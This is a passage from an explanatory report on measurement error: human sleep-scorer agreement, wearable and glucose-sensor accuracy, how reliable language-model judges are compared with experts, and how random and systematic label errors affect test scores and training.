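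In *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project*, Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues (2023) had ten scorers from seven sleep centres label the same 50 recordings. Leger, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Polysomnography in Transition*, summarize a 2022 meta-analysis of 11 studies. Choi, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring*, had three experts score 30 recordings from one hospital. Their kappas differ widely:

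| Stage | Nikkonen and colleagues | 2022 meta-analysis | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stages | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Wake | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| N1 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| N2 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| N3 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| REM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.93 |

(Every stage figure in the meta-analysis is lower than its overall figure. This couldn't happen within one set of scorings, because overall kappa is a weighted average of the kappas for each stage. Seven of the studies supplied the overall figure and the other four supplied the stages.)

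The three experts most likely reached 0.93 because they had learned to score alike. They shared an institutional background, had long experience and trained together on the manual before the study. Choi and colleagues say the result may be an upper bound. Nikkonen and colleagues saw the same effect on a smaller scale, with kappas of 0.78 to 0.85 for pairs of scorers from the same centre and as low as 0.58 for pairs from different centres. Training together makes scorers more consistent, but it doesn't show that their shared standard is right. For a study that will compare its results with other laboratories' results, 0.71 to 0.76 is a more realistic estimate.

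Some researchers think these figures still understate the problem. Bakker, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity*, found that six scorers all agreed on 46% of epochs, nine on 38% and twelve on 32%. They conclude that ambiguity is the norm, and that reports should give a probability for each stage instead of a single label. Many of them work for Philips, which makes the automatic scorer that produces such probabilities.

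Unanimity is a strict test, though, because it tends to fall as scorers are added. In these data, any two scorers agreed on about 72% of epochs. If their disagreements had fallen on epochs at random, all twelve would have agreed on only about 14%. They agreed on 32%, so the disagreements are concentrated in a set of difficult epochs.

Schyvens and colleagues compare the wearables they tested with a human kappa of 0.75, which favors the wearables because human scorers choose among five stages and most wearables among four. Merging N1 with N2 removes many of the hardest decisions. When Nikkonen and colleagues merged them, agreement between pairs of scorers rose from 79% to 84%.

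### What a single technician hides

Schyvens and colleagues had one technician score every night "to avoid interrater differences". This keeps the scoring consistent, but it makes the technician's habits a systematic error that can't be detected from the study's data.

Such habits differed widely among the ten scorers in the study by Nikkonen and colleagues. For the same 50 nights, one scorer found an average of 53 minutes of deep sleep and another found 127. These two were outliers, but the other eight still ranged from 75 to 109 minutes. Time awake ranged from 39 to 76 minutes. Scorers agreed much better on total sleep, which ranged from 410 to 447 minutes.

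On average, the Fitbit Sense's deep-sleep total in Antwerp was 4 minutes lower than the technician's. Scorers differ enough that a different technician could have made the same device appear wrong by 15 minutes or more in either direction. Its specificity would also change, since that depends on which epochs the scorer calls wake. The ranking of the six devices is more reliable because one person scored the reference for all of them, although a device whose algorithm happens to share that person's scoring biases would still have an advantage.

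Using more scorers reduces the effect of individual habits, but it can't remove a habit that the whole laboratory shares. Saeb and colleagues, for example, had two people score each night independently and a third settle their disagreements.

A laboratory can also change the sleep it measures. Leger and colleagues describe the "first night effect", in which people recorded for the first time take longer to fall asleep, wake more often and have less REM sleep. US and European regulators therefore recommend two consecutive nights in trials of sleep drugs, and researchers typically use only the second. The Antwerp, Oura and Verily results all come from a single night. A device that misses wakefulness will overestimate sleep more in a laboratory than at home if people lie awake longer in the laboratory.

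### Glucose sensors

Sleep stages are unusual because people define them partly by convention. Blood glucose is a physical quantity, but consumer sensors for it have similar problems. A continuous glucose monitor, worn on the skin, measures glucose in the fluid between cells and uses that to estimate the level in the blood.

Hutchins, Betts and colleagues (2025) tested the Abbott FreeStyle Libre 2 on 15 healthy adults in *Continuous glucose monitor overestimates glycemia*. Each person visited the laboratory seven times and each time had a glucose drink, whole fruit or some form of fruit smoothie. The researchers compared the sensor with fingerstick blood samples over the next two hours. The sensor read 0.9 mmol/L higher than the blood samples on average, both before and after eating.

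Subtracting a constant wouldn't correct these sensors as it does the heavy scale, because their fasting error differed from person to person, with a standard deviation of 0.6 mmol/L. Age, body mass index and glucose tolerance didn't explain the differences. Each participant used only two or three sensors, so some of the variation may come from the sensors rather than the people. Either way, a correction factor from one group of users could make another person's readings worse.

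Hutchins and colleagues then tried an individual correction, subtracting each person's fasting error on a given day from all their readings that day. This only reduced the sensor's overestimate of the time people spent above 7.8 mmol/L, a common upper target, from about fourfold to about twofold. One reason an overestimate remained is that the error was larger at the peak after eating, when readings cross the threshold. The sensor read 1.2 to 1.6 mmol/L too high on average at that peak.

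The sensor also ranked five of the seven drinks and foods differently from the fingerstick. It gave the commercial smoothie a glycaemic index (its effect on blood glucose relative to pure glucose) of 69, compared with 53 from the fingerstick. However, the evidence that the error depends on the food is weaker than the evidence that it depends on the person, because the gap in overall glucose response did not vary significantly between foods.

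Innocent Drinks, which makes smoothies, funded the trial and supplied test products but had no role in the design or analysis. The lower figure suits the company, so an independent replication would be useful. The reference was a handheld meter, and if it read low, the sensor would have appeared to read high by the same amount. But a constant error in the meter couldn't explain the differences between people.

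### Errors that vary with the wearer

Most validation studies recruit healthy sleepers, but people who sleep badly have more reason to buy a tracker. Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Validity and clinical utility of a wrist-worn device against polysomnography*, tested a Huawei watch on 98 people whom doctors had referred to a sleep clinic. For telling sleep from wake, kappa was 0.46 in those who turned out to have normal sleep and 0.35 in those with insomnia. The kappas' uncertainty ranges overlap, but the drop in accuracy from 90% to 83% was statistically significant.

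A drop like this can occur even if the watch has the same sensitivity and specificity for everyone. Suppose these are 0.95 and 0.45. If the wearer is awake for 10% of an eight-hour night, the watch classifies 90% of epochs correctly and overestimates sleep by about 5 minutes. If the wearer is awake for 24% of the night, it classifies 83% correctly and overestimates sleep by about 45 minutes. Sensitivity and specificity therefore transfer to new groups better than accuracy or average error does, if the two rates stay the same.

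A wearable's accuracy may vary with the wearer's health and skin tone. Schyvens and colleagues found that agreement with polysomnography tended to fall as sleep apnea became more severe, although only five of their participants had severe apnea. Optical sensors can also work less well on darker skin. Most of Schyvens and colleagues' participants had lighter skin, and the researchers didn't record skin tone systematically. Robbins and colleagues did record it, but none of their volunteers had the darkest of the six skin types on their scale.

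The reference also gets worse in some of the same groups. In the study by Choi and colleagues, kappa among experts fell from 0.93 overall to 0.86 in severe apnea, which breaks sleep into short fragments. Leger and colleagues describe a study of 20 healthy people around the age of 61 in which kappas between two experts and an algorithm ranged from 0.54 to 0.67. When a wearable disagrees with PSG in people like these, it is harder to tell how much of the disagreement comes from errors by the wearable.

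### Firmware changes

An error matrix describes one version of an algorithm. Manufacturers can replace that version with a software update, often without publishing what changed, and Schyvens and colleagues warn that such updates make sleep data harder to compare over time.

An update that makes a wearable classify sleep more accurately can still produce misleading results. Suppose an update to the Fitbit in the worked example cuts the share of light sleep mislabelled as deep from 9% to 5%. The wearer's reported deep sleep falls from 64 minutes to 53, though their sleep hasn't changed. The new figure is further from the true total of 70, even though a larger share of the minutes labelled deep is now correct. If the update arrived halfway through a drug trial, a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the drug reduces deep sleep. A control group wearing the same device over the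 same weeks would expose the error, but someone tracking their own sleep has no control group.

Researchers could check an update by running the new algorithm on raw sensor data from old recordings that already have PSG labels, but Robbins and colleagues point out that the vast majority of wearable companies don't release this data. Otherwise, researchers have to record new nights with PSG, which is slow. Stucky and colleagues finished recruiting in November 2019 and published in October 2021, and a manufacturer can change an algorithm several times in that period.

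Researchers can at least report which version of a device's algorithm they tested. Robbins and colleagues name the version of Oura's algorithm but give only the hardware model for the Apple Watch and the Fitbit. The Antwerp recordings ran from April 2023 to August 2024, long enough that an update could have caused one device's results to come from two different algorithms.

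## How accurate language-model judges are

Developers may use the same language model to grade essays, medical summaries and computer code. Its error rates differ from task to task, so no single figure describes how accurate language-model judges are.

Most of a judge's errors have one of two causes. The judge may respond to something irrelevant, such as which answer it reads first, or it may be unable to tell a wrong answer from a right one. Developers can detect the first problem without a reference, but they need one to detect the second.

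### Setting up a judge

A judge's prompt contains a question, one or more answers and some instructions. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used a typical prompt for comparing two answers. They instructed the judge to be impartial, to weigh six qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, to ignore the answers' order and length, and to write a short explanation that ends with a marker for the better answer. A program then reads the marker.

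In *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. In *single grading*, it sees one answer and gives it a score or a yes-or-no verdict, usually by following a rubric. Pairwise comparison doesn't require the judge to decide what "7 out of 10" means, but it only ranks the answers, and the better one may still be wrong. In either format, developers can supply a reference answer, so the judge only has to check for a match rather than solve the problem. They can also add worked examples or retrieved documents.

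Using language models as judges became popular after Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench in 2023. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that they found strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) notes that this was close to the agreement between human annotators, and that the 2023 study also documented biases towards longer answers and towards answers in a particular position. Because the 80% figure measures agreement with preferences in everyday chat, it is weak evidence of whether a judge can check a calculation.

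### Answer order, length and style

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues tested two judges from 2024 and five from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B). They took pairs of answers in which the better one was known, altered something that shouldn't affect the verdict and counted how many verdicts changed. Judges also change verdicts at random, so the team sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the changes between the two runs. The table shows the remaining changes per 100 verdicts.

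| Alteration | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | The five 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Pad the worse answer with redundant text | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Pad the better answer with redundant text | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Add an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
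| Rewrite one answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |

Answer order, the best-known source of bias, now has almost no effect on the 2026 judges. They score padded answers lower, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo scored them higher.

It is less clear that the large numbers in the last three rows reflect errors by the judge. Both answers in the tone and padding tests reached the correct result, so the judge was choosing on clarity and manner. Padding makes an answer worse to read, and many people would also choose a polite answer over the angry version of one maths answer, which began, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" An implausible citation is also a reason to distrust an answer. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that they would need human judgments of the same items to distinguish bias from good judgment.

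For some judges, subtracting random changes in verdict greatly reduces the measured effect of answer order. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 15% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, but it also changed 9% when the answers stayed in the same order, which leaves a difference of 6 percentage points. A study that reported only the 15% would have made the effect of order look more than twice as large.

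Results also depend on how the software reads the judge's verdict. To save money, some evaluation software skips the written response and takes whichever letter, A or B, the model rates as the more likely first word. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs of answers on which the judge would not have opened with a verdict. With the shortcut, swapping the order of the answers reversed 89.7% of verdicts, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote out its response. The shortcut barely changed the judges' accuracy in most conditions, so it mainly misleads people who are measuring bias.

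When a judge's verdict is unstable, the two answers tend to be nearly equal in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons behind most of a judge's measured inconsistency therefore often matter least for ranking models. Developers can cancel the effect of answer order by running each comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of judge calls.

### Grading with and without an answer key

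Asking a judge twice doesn't help if it can't recognize the right answer. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) measured how much judges depend on a reference. They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a group of devices is, and computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 device records. Six systems built on the model Qwen3-14B answered every question, and 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were correct. Three judges then graded the answers with different amounts of help. Youden's J is calculated from each judge's false-positive and false-negative rates.

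| Judge | Help | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Answer key | 2.3% | 0.1% | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved passages | 33.2% | 8.9% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 30.7% | 11.1% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer key | 16.6% | 10.3% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 41.1% | 45.7% | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer key | 7.3% | 17.0% | 0.76 |
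| Qwen3-8B | None | 22.4% | 58.0% | 0.20 |

When Opus had the answer key, it only had to compare two numbers within a stated tolerance, and it almost never failed. Passages from the literature could not replace the key, because eight excerpts can't confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers.

Opus's total hid these errors. With the passages, it put the systems' overall accuracy at 20.8%, almost exactly right, because the correct answers it rejected roughly balanced the wrong ones it accepted. The balance broke down when it had no help and graded the best of the six systems, which could query the database directly. That system was right 52.6% of the time, but Opus accepted 46.6% of its wrong answers and scored it at 66.4%. The two smaller judges got the ranking badly wrong. Without a key, both put first the system that had no access to any documents and was right only 4.2% of the time.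 (One of them, Qwen3-14B, was grading answers it had written itself.)

These questions are an extreme case, because a human expert couldn't check most of the answers without the database either. But Opus also accepted 35% of wrong answers to questions about a single paper. Han and colleagues suggest this is because papers report many devices, so a wrong answer often contains a real figure for the wrong device.

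*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between verdicts that a judge can read directly from the text and verdicts it has to derive. It reports a September 2026 comparison of GPT-6 Astra and other judges with JEV, a cheap model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. JEV came within about two points of GPT-6 Astra on chat quality, safety and whether supplied evidence supported an answer. It trailed by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, maths and logic puzzles, where a stronger model can often work out the answer and use it as a reference. But on long prose with no reference, every language-model judge in the study performed near chance and still reported high confidence.

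### The tendency to accept wrong answers

Many language-model judges err towards approval. The largest study of this tendency, *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, National University of Singapore, 2025), had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid, usually because the suggestion was incorrect or referred to code that didn't exist.

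Most of the judges recognized more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, 53.5%, but it recognized only 83.8% of the valid comments, the lowest share of any judge.

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 would classify 91% of these comments correctly, while a program that approved everything would classify 92.5% correctly. Such a judge would also understate differences between models. The experts found 86.5% of GPT-4's comments valid and 95.4% of Claude Opus 3's. The judge would score them at about 93% and 95%, shrinking a nine-point difference to two points.

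Jain and colleagues then tried to estimate the share of each model's comments that were valid by combining the judgments of all 14 judges. They report each method's worst-case error, the largest gap between its estimate and the experts' figure.

| Method | Worst-case error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Least accurate single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 |
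| Minority veto, after repairing missing verdicts | 2.8 |
| Regression calibrated on five models' expert labels | 1.2 |

Majority voting did badly partly because about 10% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable. A comment needed eight votes to be judged valid, so every missing verdict counted against it. After the team recovered most of those verdicts, the error fell to 4.8 points.

The minority veto rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. It recognized 95.5% of valid comments but only 30.9% of invalid ones. Out of 1,000 comments, it would wrongly reject about 42 and wrongly accept about 52. These errors nearly cancel, so its count of valid comments would be only about 10 too high. That is accurate enough for estimating a model's quality, but the veto misses too many invalid comments to screen feedback before students read it. No voting rule could have caught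 them all, because 26% of the invalid comments were accepted by every judge. The threshold of four was set using the experts' labels, so it may work less well on a new task.

The regression estimates each judge's sensitivity and specificity from expert-labelled comments and corrects for them. It depends heavily on those labels: its error was 15.8 points with none, and it only matched the veto with one labelled model. The 1.2-point figure isn't quite comparable with the others. It is the average error over six tests, each calibrated on five models and tested on the remaining one, whereas the voting figures are the largest error among six models. The regression's advantage over the veto is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the table.

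All 14 judges date from 2025 or earlier, and a newer judge on a different task can err in the other direction. Without an answer key, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 31% of correct answers to solar-cell questions and accepted 11% of wrong ones.

### Agreement with experts in specialized fields

Medicine has the most evidence on how judges compare with experts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. They summarized agreement for the studies that reported one of three common measures:

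| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement with experts | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation with experts' scores | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

Judges did best on narrow tasks with explicit criteria, such as checking individual statements in a hospital summary against the patient's record (0.89 agreement). They did worse on counselling responses, where the criteria are more subjective. These medians may be too optimistic for healthcare as a whole, because they come from a small part of the literature and a team whose judge disagreed with its experts has less reason to publish results based on that judge.

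Individual studies in the review also show that a judge's good score can drop sharply when the criterion or the test material changes. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when validating medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts.

The form of the verdict can matter as much to a judge's accuracy as the field. *RECITE* (2026) compared GPT-4o with ten experts who judged whether revised eligibility criteria for clinical trials were equivalent to the correct ones. On a scale from 0 to 4, with partial credit for near misses, the judge's kappa was 0.69, within the range of 0.53 to 0.82 between experts. Its kappa was only 0.29 for yes-or-no verdicts. A judge that is usually one point away from the experts can score well with partial credit, even though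 a one-point difference is enough to reverse a yes-or-no verdict.

Validating a judge on human-written text also doesn't ensure that it is accurate on machine-written text. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) tested judges on reports about a natural disaster. GPT-5.6 Luna's kappa with a human annotator was 0.76 on reports by professionals but 0.47 on machine-written ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash's kappa fell less, from 0.86 to 0.73. The samples were small, with 50 items of each kind, but the result is a reason to validate a judge on the kind of text it will grade, which for most developers is machine-written.

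### Replacing the judge

Companies retire old models and release new ones every few months, so a long-running evaluation will eventually change judges. *EJAI* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about the environmental effects of data centres. The system's developers used GPT-4o to check whether evidence supported its claims, then repeated the check on the same 185 claims with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-4o flagged 3.8% as unsupported, and GPT-6 Astra flagged 13.5%. If the developers had switched from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra between two versions of the system, the newer version would have seemed much worse even if its claims were just as well supported.

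It isn't clear which judge was better. Human raters flagged 9.5% of the claims, a rate between those of the two judges. GPT-4o agreed with the raters 90.0% of the time, compared with 85.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 88.6% between the raters themselves. But a judge that approved every claim would have agreed with the raters 90.5% of the time, so GPT-4o's figure is weak evidence that it can find unsupported claims. The developers sensibly report both judges' results.

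*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested whether upgrading a judge reliably improves it. The study used four datasets with human labels to compare four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax. Only two of 18 single-step upgrades produced a statistically significant improvement after correction for multiple tests, and both were from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before it.

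The gains also depended on the dataset. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3, accuracy rose from 46% to 68% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, but fell slightly on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, from 78% to 77%. No judge was best on all four datasets. Newer and larger judges were less sensitive to answer order, although MiniMax's latest model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when the answers swapped places. (Yang and colleagues didn't subtract random changes, so order may not account for all of it.)

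Two judges with no significant difference in accuracy can still give different verdicts, since both can be right 80% of the time but wrong about different items. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) presents a benchmark for whether chatbots adapt their opinions to the user. It reports that when four judges from different companies assessed the same 300 conversations, pairs of judges disagreed on 10% to 22% of them, mostly borderline ones. A change of judge could therefore change a model's score a lot if many of its conversations are borderline.

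A developer who has to change judges can have the new judge regrade the old answers. This makes the two sets of scores comparable, but it doesn't show which judge was more accurate.

### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

Developers can also test each new judge before relying on it. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents free software from the research organization RAND for doing so. The user supplies graded answers, and a language model rewrites them. Some rewrites should reverse the grade, such as one that makes a harmless answer harmful. Others should not change it, such as a paraphrase, a longer version or a change in spacing. The software also submits identical copies to the judge to measure random variation. A person can correct or reject the rewrites before the judge sees them, and the software then reports how often the judge gave the expected grade.

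RAND's team tried this on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows averages across the four judges for three benchmarks: PERSUADE (student essays graded from 1 to 6), HarmBench (harmful responses) and FORTRESS (responses about security and public safety).

| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
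| Three changes of layout | 35.0% to 52.5% | 50.0% to 61.7% | 72.5% to 82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |

Dev and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that layout disturbs judges more than paraphrasing does. On the essays, judges did about as badly on identical copies as on altered layouts, so their low scores probably reflect the difficulty of matching a grade on a six-point scale. The HarmBench results fit the conclusion, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing disturbed judges more than layout did. The study used only ten source items from each of these benchmarks, so a few items could change the pattern.

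In a separate test with 16 records of AI agents at work, the judges differed in ways that matter more in practice. When the rewrites introduced a violation of the rubric, three of the judges caught 14 of the 16, while Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, caught 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly rejected four of 16 records that the rewrites had brought into line with the rubric. Across the benchmarks, the cheapest judge, Llama 4 Maverick, tended to be the most reliable, so price is a poor guide to choosing a judge. The sample is too small to choose a judge from, but developers can run the same tests on their own data.

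### Where judges match people, and what they cost

In some settings, judges do as well as the available people. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared judges with five experts on three aspects of proposed scientific laws. The judges' kappas with the experts' combined labels were 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84, all within the range of kappas between pairs of experts. This comparison somewhat favors the judges, because a combined label is less noisy than one expert's opinion. But the judges also agreed well with each individual expert, with kappas of 0.66 to 0.88. In *EVIDENT* (2026), which tests whether agents that operate graphical interfaces rely on real evidence, three judges matched human labels on 88% to 92% of items.

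Judges occasionally exceed human agreement. On one set of technical answers, Yang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.62 for the best judge and 0.56 for people. Exceeding human agreement there is not a strong result, because people who disagree that much are a poor reference. On PandaLM, where people agreed much more (0.92), the best judge reached 0.75. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the best judge on one grading task gave exactly the right score 29.8% of the time, compared with 51.4% for human raters.

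The strongest argument for judges is their low cost. Jain and colleagues needed about 200 hours of expert time to label some 5,000 comments. Li, Miao and colleagues paid about $12 per 1,000 judgments for GPT-6 Astra, $0.39 for GPT-4.1 mini and $0.04 for JEV. At GPT-6 Astra's price, 5,000 judgments would cost around $60, although programming feedback would cost more because it is longer than some of their items. At these prices, a judge can grade every answer from every version of a model, while experts could grade only a few.

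Developers can also combine cheap and expensive judges. Li, Miao and colleagues accepted JEV's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise sent the pair to GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 pairs, the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41% as much. On two new sets of harder questions, it matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy but sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 Astra and cost only a quarter less. Even this saving required 100 labelled examples to set the confidence threshold for each new set.

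## What random and systematic errors do to training and to test scores

Two instruments that are each wrong on 10% of items can have very different effects on a model, depending on which items they get wrong. Training on one instrument's labels may produce a model that is almost always right, while training on the other's produces a model that keeps making mistakes on certain kinds of items.

### Kinds of error

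*Random error* changes unpredictably from one measurement to the next, so it averages out over many measurements. *Systematic error* recurs in the same direction under the same circumstances. *Differential error* varies in size or frequency between cases or groups. The glucose sensors in the trial by Hutchins and colleagues had systematic error, because they read too high on average, and differential error, because the excess varied from person to person.

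Differential errors are especially harmful in comparisons. If a band adds 40 minutes to everyone's sleep, a trial comparing a drug with a placebo still gives the right difference. But if the band adds 40 minutes only for people who lie awake a lot, and the drug reduces the number of people who do, the trial will understate the drug's benefit.

For quantities, statisticians also distinguish between classical error and Berkson error, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson:

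- Classical: reading = true value + error, where the error is unrelated to the true value.
- Berkson: true value = assigned value + error, where the error is unrelated to the assigned value.

Classical error, such as the error of a noisy bathroom scale, makes readings vary more than the true values. Berkson error, which arises when, for example, a survey assigns every resident the average sleep of their district, makes readings vary less. The Oura ring's deep-sleep totals varied less from person to person than the laboratory's, so its errors can't be purely classical.

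Many correction methods assume classical error anyway. In *Denoising Data with Measurement Error Using a Reproducing Kernel-Based Diffusion Model*, Yi, Matabuena and colleagues (2025) clean up data from continuous glucose monitors, assuming that errors average zero and are independent of the true level. The errors of the sensors Hutchins and colleagues tested met neither condition.

### Noise in an input flattens a slope

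Suppose a researcher wants to know how much an extra hour of sleep improves a memory score. The slope of a regression line is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the input. If a band measures sleep with classical error, the error is unrelated to memory, so the covariance stays the same. But the error adds its own variance to the input, which makes the divisor larger:

observed slope = true slope × variance of true sleep / (variance of true sleep + variance of error)

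The fraction on the right is the *reliability ratio*. If true sleep has a standard deviation of 60 minutes and the band's error has a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the ratio is 3,600 / (3,600 + 900), or 0.8. A true benefit of 10 points per hour then appears as 8. This shrinkage is called *attenuation*, and recruiting more people doesn't reduce it. Averaging four readings per person would raise the ratio to 0.94 if the readings' errors were independent.

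Random noise in the memory score would leave the slope alone, but it would weaken the correlation. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula in 1904 that covers noise in both variables:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.6 × √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.45. Researchers can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the same square root. But they usually get the reliabilities from repeated measurements, which miss errors that stay constant for each person, so the correction can be too small.

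Berkson error doesn't flatten the slope of a straight-line relationship. If true sleep is the district average plus a deviation unrelated to that average, the deviation only adds scatter around the line.

The flattened slope is the right one for predicting memory from this band's readings, because an unusually high reading is probably partly error. It becomes wrong if someone applies the model to readings from a more accurate device, or uses the slope to estimate how much an extra hour of sleep would improve memory.

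### What a judge's errors do to a score

A judge's score follows the same formula as the wristband's count of sleeping epochs in the first section, with right answers in place of true sleep. Collecting the terms that contain true accuracy gives

measured score = J × true accuracy + (1 − specificity)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrate this with a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so J is 0.6:

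| True accuracy | Measured score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 100% | 90% |

This judge scores models too high when their true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. At 75% the errors cancel, because the judge wrongly rejects 7.5 of every 100 answers and wrongly accepts another 7.5. A real gain of 10 points always raises the measured score by 6.

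The shrunken gain is harder to distinguish from chance. Detecting it takes roughly 1/J² times as many items as a perfect judge would need, or 2.8 times as many here. (Developers who know the judge's error rates can invert the formula to correct a score, as a later section explains.)

If J is positive and the judge has the same error rates for every model, a more accurate model still gets a higher expected score. Many developers only want to know which model is better, so this judge may be good enough for them. With differential error, where the error rates vary between models, a less accurate model can get the higher score. Suppose model A is right 70% of the time and model B 65%, but B's wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge's specificity is 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. With a sensitivity of 0.9 for both, A's expected score is 72% and B's is 76%.

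Gaps at least this large occur in practice. When Claude Opus 5.5 graded the solar-cell answers without a key, it was far more lenient towards the best of the six systems.

The formula also applies to errors in an answer key if the model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's. If a yes-or-no key is wrong on a random 10% of items, a perfect model scores 90% and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. A model that has learned the key's mistakes can score higher than both, as the next section explains.

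### Learning from randomly wrong labels

Random errors do much less harm in training than in a test score. Suppose an instrument labels 100 nearly identical epochs of a sleeper who is awake, and gets a random 30 wrong. A model that can't tell the epochs apart will give them all the majority label, "awake". It is then right on all 100, even though only 70 of its training labels were correct.

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved a general version of this. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers by searching travellers' luggage and sometimes gets the result wrong. Each label has the same probability *η* of being flipped, independently of the others, and *η* is below one half. Suppose a candidate rule has a true error rate of *d*. It disagrees with a label either when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right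 and the label is wrong:

disagreement = d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + (1 − 2η)d

With 30% of labels flipped, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of them and a rule that errs on 10% of travellers disagrees with 34%. Every rule looks worse than it is, but their ranking stays the same, so the official can choose the rule with the fewest disagreements.

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) shows that flipping labels at a uniform rate below 50% moves each input's probability of a positive label towards one half but never across it. The best possible classifier picks the more probable label for every input, so the flips don't change it.

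Random label errors increase the amount of data needed for training. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) derives a bound in which the number of examples grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the probability that a label is wrong. Compared with error-free labels, this means 1.6 times as many examples when 10% of labels are wrong, 6.25 times as many at 30% and 100 times as many at 45%. At 50%, the labels carry no information, so no amount of data helps.

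The official in Angluin and Laird's example wants to be 98% sure of getting a rule that is right at least 80% of the time. With 1,000 candidate rules, the bound shows that about 1,600 travellers are enough when 20% of the labels are wrong, and about 14,400 when 40% are. Fewer may be enough, because the bound covers the worst case.

The theorem can be hard to apply in practice because finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take an infeasible amount of computation. The theorem also suggests a way to estimate *η*, the rate at which the labels are wrong. If one of the candidate rules is perfect, its disagreement rate equals *η*, so the lowest disagreement rate in a large sample estimates *η*. When no candidate is perfect, that rate reflects both the rule's errors and the instrument's.

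### Unequal error rates move the threshold

Most instruments err more on one label than on the other. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues worked out what happens when the chance that a label is flipped depends only on the item's true label.

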